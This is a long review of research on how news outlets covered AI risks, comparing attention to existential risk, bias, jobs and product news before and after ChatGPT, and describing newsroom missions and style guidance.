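Suppose two coders read ten articles and record whether each one mentions losing control of AI. Both say no to eight and yes to one, and they disagree about the last, so the observed disagreement is one in ten, or 0.1. Together they made 20 judgements, 3 yes and 17 no. The chance that two of these judgements, drawn at random, would differ is 2 × 3/20 × 17/19, or about 0.27. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.27, or about 0.63.

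An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on results of 0.80 or more and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. These two coders fail this test, although they agreed on nine of the ten articles. If they had agreed on five yeses and four noes, the same 90 percent agreement would have given an alpha of 0.81. Mentions of extinction were rare in AI news before ChatGPT, so a high percentage of agreement about them is weak evidence of reliable coding.

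### Fear of losing control

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered the longest period. Fast and Horvitz collected every New York Times article from 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. For each paragraph, they paid three online workers to rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark any hopes and concerns it expressed.

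AI's share of the paper's articles was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control, as in films such as "Ex Machina", had more than tripled since the 1980s, and worry about jobs had also increased sharply.

Fear of losing control of AI became three times as common, but from a very low level. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of it in 30 years of coverage, and some of those may be mistakes. To avoid missing rare concerns, they counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers who read it marked the concern as present. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it counted were not about that subject. Requiring two workers to agree removed the mistakes but also excluded 41 percent of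 the genuine cases.

A bigger difficulty is that the list of concerns the workers could choose from had no entry for bias or surveillance, though it included loss of control, war, lost jobs, machines without ethics and cyborg soldiers. The study therefore shows that fear of losing control grew, but not whether it ever overtook concern about biased software. In fairness to the study, ProPublica published "Machine Bias" only weeks before the data end.

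Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covered far more outlets in *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They used lists of phrases to look for four frames in these articles. They found 1,702 articles that treated AI as a race between countries or companies, 688 that described it replacing human work, 670 that described an economic gold rush and 480 about "killer robots". As a share of AI articles, the killer robots frame peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the race frame. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, appearing in 0.2 percent of AI articles.

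The killer robots category is an imperfect stand-in for coverage of long-term risk, because its search phrases included "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war" as well as "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". Imbrie and colleagues connect the 2015 peak with a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, so the peak may have little to do with Hawking's or Musk's warnings.

The sources are also an unusual sample of journalism. They leave out the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and The Verge, and about 43 percent of the AI articles came from three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, where no editor chose the content. In the New York Times, where editors did choose it, killer robots were the *most* common of the four frames, with 121 of 312 uses. Imbrie and colleagues also noticed a frame about biased systems but left it for future research.

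A smaller study, the University of Delaware thesis *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), examined three major newspapers and one cable news network. Here too, one of the two most common frames was Frankenstein's monster, in which science escapes its makers' control. Most of the coverage was nevertheless positive about AI. The two findings are compatible, since an article can open with a reference to the Terminator and still praise the product.

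### AI as business news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

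Elon Musk came up in 12 percent of the articles, though some of these mentions may concern the self-driving software his car company promotes rather than warnings of doom. Left-leaning outlets paid more attention to present harms, emphasising discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy, while right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They coded 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They report sampling from a total of 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. By those newspaper figures, the New York Times supplied two-thirds of the articles, so the findings largely reflect its coverage.

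Their coders' agreement averaged 0.8 on a trial batch of 40 articles, but by a formula that tends to give higher scores than Krippendorff's. The formula, from William Perreault and Laurence Leigh, accounts for how many answers coders can choose from but not how often they choose each one. It would give 0.89 to both of the ten-article examples above. For a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.8 means the coders agreed on 82 percent of the articles.

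Business was the main topic of 35 percent of the articles, and science and technology was the main topic of 24 percent. People from companies appeared as sources in 65 percent, and scientists in 29 percent. About 53 percent mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48 percent at least one risk, but the balance varied by subject. Among articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 mentioned only risks.

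Reporters mentioned AI's shortcomings, job losses and privacy more often than other risks, and described them more concretely than threats to human existence. Ethics came up in 8 percent of articles in 2017 and 27 percent in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica revelations.

Chuan and colleagues classified 34 newspaper articles as mainly about "threat" and 25 as mainly about ethics. They do not define "threat", so some of the 34 may concern hackers or armies. Still, their figures do not show that newspapers covered present harms such as bias and privacy more than AI's other dangers.

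Reviews of the research also describe mostly positive coverage, rather than a press preoccupied with near-term or long-term harm. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found a large increase in coverage, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A factsheet from CAIS, a German centre for internet research, reaches the same conclusion. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the factsheet relies on several of the same counts, including those of Fast and Horvitz and of Chuan and colleagues.

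Nielsen also reports that many computer scientists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. The counts don't support this complaint for the years before ChatGPT, though such stories certainly existed and the people who build AI may well remember them best.

Even in medicine, where a faulty product could injure someone, critical coverage was thin. Frost and Carter (2020) studied news about AI tools that look for disease and stated their result in the paper's title, *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*.

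### What articles about AI ethics worried about

Present harms came first in articles that were already about ethics. In *AI in the headlines*, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) searched a news database for terms such as "artificial intelligence" within two words of terms such as "ethics" or "moral". Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 254 English-language articles from 2014 to October 2018, just over half of them from 2018.

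Prejudice came up most often, with 57 mentions, followed by privacy with 55, a lack of transparency with 45 and lost jobs with 39. Weapons had 29. Neither extinction nor loss of control was among the ten most common issues, though "safety", with 19 mentions, might include a little of both. The researchers judged most of the articles balanced or neutral (173), 55 critical and 26 enthusiastic.

The search terms probably account for some of this ranking. A reporter writing about a biased hiring program is likely to use the word "ethics", while one writing about machines that might kill everyone can easily omit it. *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), NC State's interview with the researchers, describes reporters as doing a good job with a complex subject. The same problem limits this praise, which covers only reporters who had taken up the subject. Ouchchy and colleagues found even this coverage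 shallow. They counted only three recommendations that dealt with bias, compared with the 57 mentions of prejudice.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software instead of human coders, which allowed them to cover 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. This choice of outlets makes their count the most relevant to specialist technology journalism. The software gave more weight to words that were frequent in one article and rare in the others, then grouped articles with similar vocabulary. They found that coverage of AI spread quickly into many kinds of news in the mid-2010s and became more critical over time.

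Nguyen and Hekman measured attention to risk by searching for words associated with surveillance, biased data, cyberwar and cybercrime, and disinformation. Fast and Horvitz's list was nearly the reverse, since it included loss of control but not bias. So neither study could have shown which kind of risk got more coverage.

### Three newspapers in the year before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) gives separate percentages for near-term and long-term risk. The study covers the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022, ending five months before the release of ChatGPT. It includes articles if the database listed AI as a main subject and the title or first paragraph dealt with it. 208 articles met these criteria: 100 from the Journal, 60 from the Times and 48 from the Post. Three graduate students coded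 them on 40 variables, and agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.80.

The three newspapers' AI coverage grew steadily from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then declined. It rose sharply in 2023.

Of the 208 articles, 90 percent focused on the present, and only five were entirely about the future. About a quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality; 27 percent mentioned concerns about power, regulation and oversight; and 20 percent mentioned surveillance or privacy. Nine percent mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Five articles mentioned mass unemployment, a common prediction in the 2010s.

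The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used it usually complained about hype. Among the exceptions was a Post columnist who wrote in June 2022, while discussing whether a Google chatbot might be alive, that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

These papers mentioned bias nearly three times as often as runaway or unforeseen risk. Their most common criticism was that AI did not work very well, which 53 percent of the articles said in some form. The Times, for example, looked back at IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz in 2011 but then fell short of IBM's grand plans. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, urged Post readers to help "cool the fever-pitch hype". Such articles are sceptical about AI without necessarily describing it as harmful.

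The articles were slightly favourable overall. Benefits dominated in 46 percent and costs in 37 percent, but the papers differed a lot:

| Newspaper | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 27% | 58% |

The Journal supplied almost half of the articles and was by far the most positive, so it accounts for most of the overall lead for benefits. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 percent to 40. In the Times and the Post together, costs led by 46 percent to 34.

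Tone varied even more with the people quoted. An article could quote several kinds of source, so the groups in the first five rows of this table overlap:

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from companies | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Experts outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Politicians and officials | 35 | 63% | 14% |
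| Activists | 8 | 88% | 13% |
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Vicsek and colleagues classified the people quoted by whether they had a stake in the product under discussion. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted sources by employer, which makes a university scientist look independent. Many of the academics quoted did have a stake, because they were describing systems they had built themselves. Articles that quoted only people with a stake were about six times as likely to be mostly positive as articles that quoted none.

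The subject of an article may determine both its sources and its tone, so the quotes may not have produced the tone. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, and a reporter looking into a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer. Reporters also didn't always adopt their sources' views. Among articles that quoted only people invested in the product, 38 percent at the Times and 7 percent at the Journal still emphasised drawbacks. At the Times, this was usually because the journalist added their own criticisms.

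### Present products and present harms

The 90 percent of articles that focused on the present include stories about products as well as stories about harms, so the figure does not show that editors put present harms first. In June 2022 the Journal reported that Amazon was training its Alexa assistant to imitate the voices of real people, including dead ones. That story counts as coverage of the present, as does one about a man whom police arrested because a program confused him with someone else. Coverage of products was much more common than coverage of harms in these years. Most of the British articles were about products and company announcements, and three-quarters of the articles in the American papers did not mention bias or inequality.

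In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 48 percent of the articles that dealt solely with the present were mostly about costs and 39 percent were mostly about benefits. Articles that also looked ahead were more favourable, because most comparisons between the present and the future predicted improvement. Before ChatGPT, these newspapers' speculation about the future was much more likely to be cheerful than apocalyptic, so a newsroom that cut back on speculation would mainly have cut optimistic predictions.

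Three elite American newspapers gave present harms more attention than long-term risk in 2021–22. The evidence for earlier years is patchier, but fears of killer robots or lost control may well have received more coverage around 2015, before reporters had many investigations of biased software to write about. In every general sample of AI coverage, the most common subject was product or business news rather than present harms.

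The counts are also a poor measure of prominence. In a tally of mentions, a sentence on bias near the end of a business story counts the same as an investigation that took a year. Nor can the counts show that the pattern of coverage was deliberate. Editors may have passed over runaway AI because they thought it was science fiction, or because no famous scientist resigned over it and no company head warned about it that year. Written newsroom guidance against hype is better evidence of intent.

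The figures from 2021–22 are fairly clear evidence against the distraction hypothesis. Only 9 percent of articles mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk, so warnings of catastrophe in those papers cannot have taken much space from stories about bias. Before ChatGPT arrived, those stories competed for space mainly with news about what companies were launching. That could have changed afterward, when the number of AI stories soared.

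## Counts of news coverage since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and news outlets soon published several times as much about AI as before. The finding that three American newspapers barely mentioned runaway AI in 2021–22 may therefore be a poor guide to later years. Researchers have since examined tens of thousands of newer articles, often using language models to read them. They found more discussion of danger, but extinction was still a small part of it, and its measured share depends heavily on how they sorted the articles.

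### More coverage and more danger

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They left out subscription sites such as the New York Times. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. The abstract gives the rise as tenfold, which fits the five Indian sites but not the whole sample.

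To measure changes in language, the researchers used semantic frames, a concept from linguistics that is narrower than Entman's news frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles. The word "warning", for example, evokes a frame with one role for whoever gives the warning and another for its topic. Software labelled about 420,000 frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out 19 kinds related to danger. The share of articles containing at least one of these rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The "warning" frame rose from 37 occurrences to 845 and tripled as a share of all frames.

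A sentence about danger may describe AI as the remedy, as when software detects fraud. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in 31 to 35 percent of the earlier sentences, depending on the reader, and in 64 to 68 percent of the later ones. They also noted what kind of danger it was. The table gives the two readers' counts, out of 200 sentences per period:

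| Danger from AI | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 21–23 | 33–35 |
| Lost jobs | 5–6 | 11–16 |
| Crime and cheating | 4–9 | 16–17 |
| Specific reported cases | 0–6 | 7–11 |
| Broad or unspecified | 26–32 | 56–61 |

The largest increase was in mentions of "AI risks" that didn't specify the risks. Mentions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, grew only as fast as overall coverage, appearing in about 1.9 percent of articles both before the release (15 articles) and after it (100 articles). The table has no line for bias or surveillance, so neither can be compared with extinction.

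ChatGPT may not have caused all of this change. Some outlets had hardly covered AI before, so the later articles come from a different mix of newsrooms. Only about 1 percent of Fox News's articles in the sample, for example, came from the first six months. The sample also runs to 31 May 2023, and some of the extra warnings were reports of the open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

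Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) studied 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues report that Roe and Perkins identified a general effort to demystify the technology. Many stories in those months were explaining what a chatbot was. The study can't measure how coverage changed after ChatGPT came out because it has no headlines from before the release.

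### Existential risk in the news of 27 countries

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the most direct ranking of risks. They used GDELT, a database that logs online news around the world, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only national news outlets with a rating for political leaning and downloaded 42,853 articles, 43 percent of them American. Most of the articles they could not download had dead links or were behind paywalls.

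GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then went through the articles and summarised each negative effect of AI in a sentence. It produced 47,731 of these statements from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 statements by hand, adding new categories where an existing list of AI risks had none that fitted, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could fall into several categories:

| Category | Share of articles | What it includes |
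|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, bias, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

These are shares of the articles that mentioned some negative effect. Existential risk appeared in less than 3 percent of all the AI articles downloaded. Discrimination and bias, which are part of the second category, appeared in 13.0 percent of the articles that mentioned a negative effect, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Vicsek and colleagues found the same ranking before ChatGPT, with a wider gap.

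Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news media seem more concerned with tangible present risks than with the dangers of superintelligence. Their figures show that extinction ranked low, but they don't establish that harms already happening ranked high. They asked GPT-4o for harms that had affected people or *might* affect them, so their "societal" risks include many forecasts. The largest part of that category is economic risk, at 25.3 percent of articles, and much of the news about AI and jobs is prediction. Their examples of societal risks also include one that most people would call long-term, which is that AI might devise financial mechanisms too complicated for any human to understand, so that people lose control of the financial system.

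Even the low ranking depends partly on how the researchers grouped the risks. They began with 12 categories and dropped six because GPT-4o's sorting matched their own too poorly. If all 12 are ranked by number of statements, existential risk comes ninth. In the hand-sorted sample, which used 30 finer kinds of risk, it came eighth, with 38 statements to 37 for discrimination and bias. It falls so far behind in the published table partly because "societal" combines six of these finer kinds, while "existential" is still one.

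GPT-4o also seems to have overcounted existential risk. In the hand-sorted sample, it found 95 percent of the existential statements, but a quarter of the statements it put in that category belonged elsewhere. Correcting for both errors would lower the 7.2 percent figure to about 6 percent. The printed instructions to the model define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, which looks like a copying mistake. The results suggest that the model classified statements by the category's name rather than by this definition.

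Existential risk was slightly more common in European and Middle Eastern outlets (9.0 percent) than in North American ones (6.7 percent), and least common in African ones. It was also more common in right-wing outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-wing ones (6.8 percent). The figure for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand was much higher, at 23.1 percent, but it probably means little because the sample had hardly any such outlets. Three articles out of 13 would give the same percentage.

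### The same warning in two sets of categories

The same three researchers soon did a similar count, this time using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven groups. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used the same search terms and the same months, and found 12,385 articles that mentioned a harm.

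Existential risk has no group of its own among the seven. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with software that makes mistakes or that nobody can explain. That group appeared in 14.4 percent of the Australian articles, 20.1 percent of the American ones and 21.4 percent of the Israeli ones.

Allaham and colleagues found a warning in American right-wing outlets that AI might annihilate humankind. Under the first set of categories, this is an existential risk, a separate class that appeared in 7.2 percent of articles. Under the second, it belongs to a group that appeared in a fifth of American articles and also includes a complaint in left-wing outlets that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily. The warning therefore looks marginal in the first chart and part of a substantial theme in the second, so someone could choose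 a chart to support either side of an argument about whether the press was obsessed with rogue machines.

Other catastrophes belong to other groups. AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons counts as "malicious actors and misuse", along with fraud and election propaganda. That group was the most common in Britain, at 38.0 percent. People gradually handing their decisions over to machines counts as "human-computer interaction", the least common group in all six countries.

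The search terms also matter, though probably less. Both studies used a list that includes "facial recognition", "predictive policing" and "deepfake", but not "superintelligence" or "existential risk". Nine of the terms came from articles in the AI Incident Database, which covers things that have already gone wrong. Most articles about superintelligence also contain the words "artificial intelligence", so the search will still have found them. But the search would also have found stories about facial recognition that never mentioned AI, and it had fewer terms that could do the same for stories about extinction, so any resulting bias would be towards present harms.

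*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used software to find themes instead of sorting texts into fixed categories. It covered 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, with the posts ending in April 2023. The software placed words used in similar ways close together in a mathematical space and then looked for clusters, which the researchers named.

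The newspaper clusters the researchers list include "Bias", "Job Replacement" and "Misinformation". Their "Existential Risk" cluster, with words such as "singularity" and "wipe out", came from Twitter. The closest newspaper equivalent was "X-risk Campaigns", where "doomsday" appears next to "autonomous weapons". This may mean that extinction was a more distinct subject on social media than in newspapers. The evidence is weak because the researchers print only some of their clusters, and the existence of a cluster doesn't show how often people wrote about its subject. The newspaper cluster also mixes extinction with the campaign against killer robots, as Imbrie and colleagues did in their earlier count.

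Anthis and colleagues also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, and they raise a problem that counting topics cannot solve. A warning that superintelligence is coming and governments must regulate it may reach people only as the news that superintelligence is coming, which investors might find exciting. They did not measure how often this happens, but the possibility means that a high count of extinction stories does not necessarily indicate a more frightened audience.

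### What "bias" means on the left and on the right

For the United States, Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. These are the shares of articles that mentioned each group of risks:

| Group of risks | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
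| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but their articles were largely about discrimination against conservatives. They complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT favoured the left because it had learned from Wikipedia. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant because facial recognition had matched her face to a carjacking suspect's.

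Both kinds of story are about AI systems already in use, so both would count as coverage of present harms. Editors at both sorts of outlet could truthfully say they put present harms first, yet their coverage would have almost nothing in common. Coverage of present harms in these outlets is not necessarily the kind of reporting ProPublica did on court software, though the phrase often suggests it.

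The right-wing group makes up only about 6 percent of the American articles, mostly from sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. The split may also be mainly American. Allaham and colleagues note that Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines from early 2023.

### Cautionary morals in North American newspapers

Several researchers have asked whether American coverage is gloomier than other countries'. Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared news about AI in 12 countries and found relatively more negative coverage in North America, according to Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*. Piper and Pearman wanted to know why. Instead of counting topics, they asked what lesson each story taught. They proceeded as follows:

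1. They collected 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, dated from January 2022 to 9 September 2024.
2. GPT-4o named three central topics for each article. They kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of the three. From the rest they drew 1,000 per region for comparison.
3. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote the moral of every article in one sentence. To reduce the influence of any one wording, they used eight versions of the question, one per article, chosen at random.
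4. The models then boiled each moral down to at most three keywords, avoiding words like "technology".
5. Piper and Pearman called a moral cautionary if the keywords included any of 13 terms, among them "risk", "privacy", "fairness" and "safety".

Human readers judged 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant, but the two models' lists of the most frequent keywords had only low or moderate overlap.

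Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles than in articles from elsewhere. The models had also classified each article's portrayal of AI as positive, neutral or negative. When Piper and Pearman accounted for this portrayal, the gap fell to 5.0 points.

The difference fell because North American newspapers ran a larger share of negative articles about AI, and negative articles are more likely to have a cautionary moral. About 33 percent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. For Gemini and one wording of the question, the regression implies that a North American article has about a 77 percent chance of having a cautionary moral if it portrays AI negatively, 65 percent if neutrally and 39 percent if positively. North American newspapers would therefore have had more cautionary morals even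 if every region drew the same lessons from the same kind of story. Comparing articles that portray AI the same way removes this part of the difference, which is about 10 points. The remaining 5 points are mostly a gap with China and India, while the gap with the Middle East practically disappears.

Piper and Pearman take this to mean that the caution comes largely from general negativity in North American news, not from special concern about AI. Their adjustment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it controls for how each article portrayed AI. A newspaper that was especially worried about AI would both portray it badly and draw cautionary lessons, so the adjustment removes some of the concern they were trying to detect.

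The comparison articles, which were mainly about other subjects, provide separate evidence of general negativity. Of the North American ones, 40.8 percent were negative, compared with 15 to 25 percent elsewhere. By this measure, American and Canadian newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects. But the questions given to the models, as printed, are about how the story represents AI, even for these articles, some of which scarcely mention it, so it is unclear what their answers measure. The comparison also sets independent newspapers against China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party controls and which has its own reasons to write favorably about Chinese technology.

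The main limitation here is that the cautionary keywords don't always distinguish near-term from long-term risk. "Privacy" and "fairness" suggest present harms, but "risk" and "safety" could refer to a faulty car or to a global catastrophe. The words most typical of North American coverage include "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which sound more like complaints about companies than fear of machines.

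### Whether stories about extinction displaced others

Nobody appears to have tested whether the distraction hypothesis holds for news space. The closest evidence comes from the sentences that Ryazanov and colleagues read by hand, and it is mixed. After ChatGPT's release, the existential share fell from about a third to about a quarter of sentences where AI was the danger, but rose from about 11 percent to 17 percent of all danger-related sentences. The samples are so small that either change could be due to chance.

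Coverage of every listed kind of danger almost certainly grew in absolute terms, because danger-related frames became more than nine times as numerous and none of the listed kinds shrank as a share of them. A reader in May 2023 would have come across far more about AI in connection with both extinction and lost jobs than a year earlier.

The 27-country count sets a rough limit on how far existential risk could have displaced other harms in the news. Fewer than 3 percent of all the AI articles mentioned existential risk, and many of those will have mentioned other harms as well. Even if each had replaced a story about bias or surveillance, the loss over nearly three years would have been modest. That is an average, though, and the loss could have been much larger in the week of a big warning. None of these counts records which stories led the front page.

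A proper test of displacement would use a fixed list of outlets and count each one's weekly stories on extinction and on present harms. It would need counts rather than shares, because a topic's share of coverage can fall while its number of stories rises. Checking whether one count falls as the other rises would not be enough, because both tend to rise in busy weeks for AI news, which could hide any displacement.

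The researcher would therefore need a burst of extinction news whose timing was unrelated to present harms. The statement of 30 May 2023 is a good candidate, since its organisers chose the date. Suppose an outlet would have run ten stories about present harms in the following fortnight, based on earlier months. If it ran six, and outlets that ignored the statement had no similar drop, that would be evidence that extinction news had displaced coverage of present harms. If it ran fourteen, the warning would seem to have drawn attention to AI's other problems. The researcher would also have to allow for product launches in the same weeks and count front-page stories separately.

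Allaham and colleagues already have articles from that period sorted by type of risk, so someone could try a rough version of the test now. It would leave out the last two years, because both of their collections end in October 2024. The two papers from 2026 use news from no later than June and September 2024, and no comparable count seems to cover 2025 or 2026. The September 2026 argument over slowing down AI would give researchers a second date for the test, by which time far more of the harms that newspapers forecast have had a chance to happen.

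## How newsrooms organised and funded their AI coverage

Mission statements, stylebooks and grant announcements can show what editors and funders intended in a way that article counts can't, and several of them openly put present harms first. But most come from nonprofit newsrooms, foundations and academics, and few general newspapers have published anything similar about how they choose AI stories.

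### Missions and story checklists

Julia Angwin, one of the reporters behind "Machine Bias", co-founded the nonprofit newsroom The Markup to do more work of that kind. In *Welcome to The Markup!*, Angwin (2020) described its three-step method. Reporters build or collect a dataset that can test a hypothesis, invite outside experts and even the company under investigation to find faults in the analysis, and then publish the data and the code.

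In her farewell letter, published by The Markup (2023), Angwin described how the newsroom chose its subjects. Reporters filled out a checklist before starting an investigation, beginning with scale, or how many people the problem affected. Scale mattered more than novelty. The Markup spent nearly a year measuring how far Google favoured its own products in search results, although anyone using Google could see that it did. Reporters also needed a claim that evidence could prove or disprove. Angwin's example of a bad hypothesis was that Facebook is "irredeemably bad", while her example of a good one was that Facebook broke its promise to stop recommending political groups during the American presidential election, which The Markup tested and confirmed.

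An extinction warning scores poorly on this checklist because extinction has not affected anyone so far and no dataset can test the prediction. The Markup's reporters could have ignored long-term risk without discussing whether they believed in it. The letter shows that they chose to favour measurable harm, but their views on runaway AI can only be inferred. Reporters could still use the method to cover some long-term risks. They could check whether an AI company ran the safety tests it promised, which is the same kind of question as whether Facebook kept its word about political groups.

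The news site Vox also chose subjects by their importance when it launched its Future Perfect section in October 2018, but it chose different ones. The section's coverage is based on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its lead writer, Dylan Matthews, told Nieman Lab in *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) that traditional news sections gave some important topics too little coverage.

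In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk, Kelsey Piper described what the Future Perfect desk published in its first year. There were long articles that made the case for worrying about AI or engineered diseases, and news stories about advances in AI for readers concerned about the long-term future. The desk also published a great deal about global poverty and factory farming, which are present harms, though not ones that AI causes. Long-term risk was only part of its work, and it had three writers at the time to cover everything.

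Both newsrooms cared about how many people a problem affected. The Markup counted people already affected by a technology and wanted data on them. Future Perfect was also willing to consider future generations, and to rely on arguments where no data existed. This difference over what counts as evidence seems to explain their choices better than any difference in how much they cared about people.

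Piper was not sure that more coverage of AI would help. Piper thought that any developer, including a government or a nonprofit, might run into technical problems that regulation wouldn't solve. If journalists convinced millions of people of a simpler story, that technology companies will do something stupid unless governments regulate them, the coverage could make it harder to act on those problems.

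The Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting in outside newsrooms, has been the most explicit about which AI risks it puts first. When it launched its AI Accountability Network, it cited the use of AI in policing, criminal justice and hiring (Pulitzer Center, 2022). The first ten fellows worked on these subjects and on welfare, surveillance, migration and border control, according to RCFP, the press-freedom group that gave them free legal help.

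The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduced nine more fellows in September 2026. It contrasted reporting on the "real and current impact" of AI with the "inevitability and extinction narratives" that it accused Big Tech of pushing. The new fellows will investigate data centres, surveillance and the models governments use to make decisions. The Center has clearly and deliberately put AI's current impact ahead of extinction risk, at least in the reporting it funds.

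### Written guidance

The Associated Press (AP) publishes a stylebook that many American newsrooms follow, and in August 2023 it added guidance on covering AI. Among the mistakes AP tells journalists to avoid, Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, lists "focusing entirely on far-off futures over current-day concerns" and quoting company representatives on the power of their technology without checking their claims. According to Fortune (2023), AP also says in the guidance that successful AI stories show how the tools "are affecting many areas of our lives".

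Under the AP's guidance, a reporter covering something like the May 2023 statement on extinction, which company heads signed, would still write the story. The reporter would also ask an outside expert whether the companies' systems were as powerful as the signatories implied, and mention problems the same companies' products were already causing. The guidance ranks present problems above future ones, since Meir lists no corresponding warning against stories that deal only with the present, but the word "entirely" makes the ranking mild.

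The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, offered stricter advice, which they based on more than 50 articles from five publications. They were mainly concerned with hype about products, such as a New York Times feature on grading software that drew almost entirely on the company that made it. Three of their pitfalls would nevertheless affect how a reporter handled an extinction warning:

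- **Attributing agency to AI (pitfall 1).** This includes implying that AI systems may soon act without human supervision. A reporter who took it literally could describe a loss of control only as somebody else's opinion.
- **Unjustified claims about future progress (pitfall 7).** The reporter would ask what evidence supported the forecast, and would call it speculation if there was none.
- **Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral (pitfall 11).** The reporter would tell readers what stake the person had in AI and also quote someone without one.

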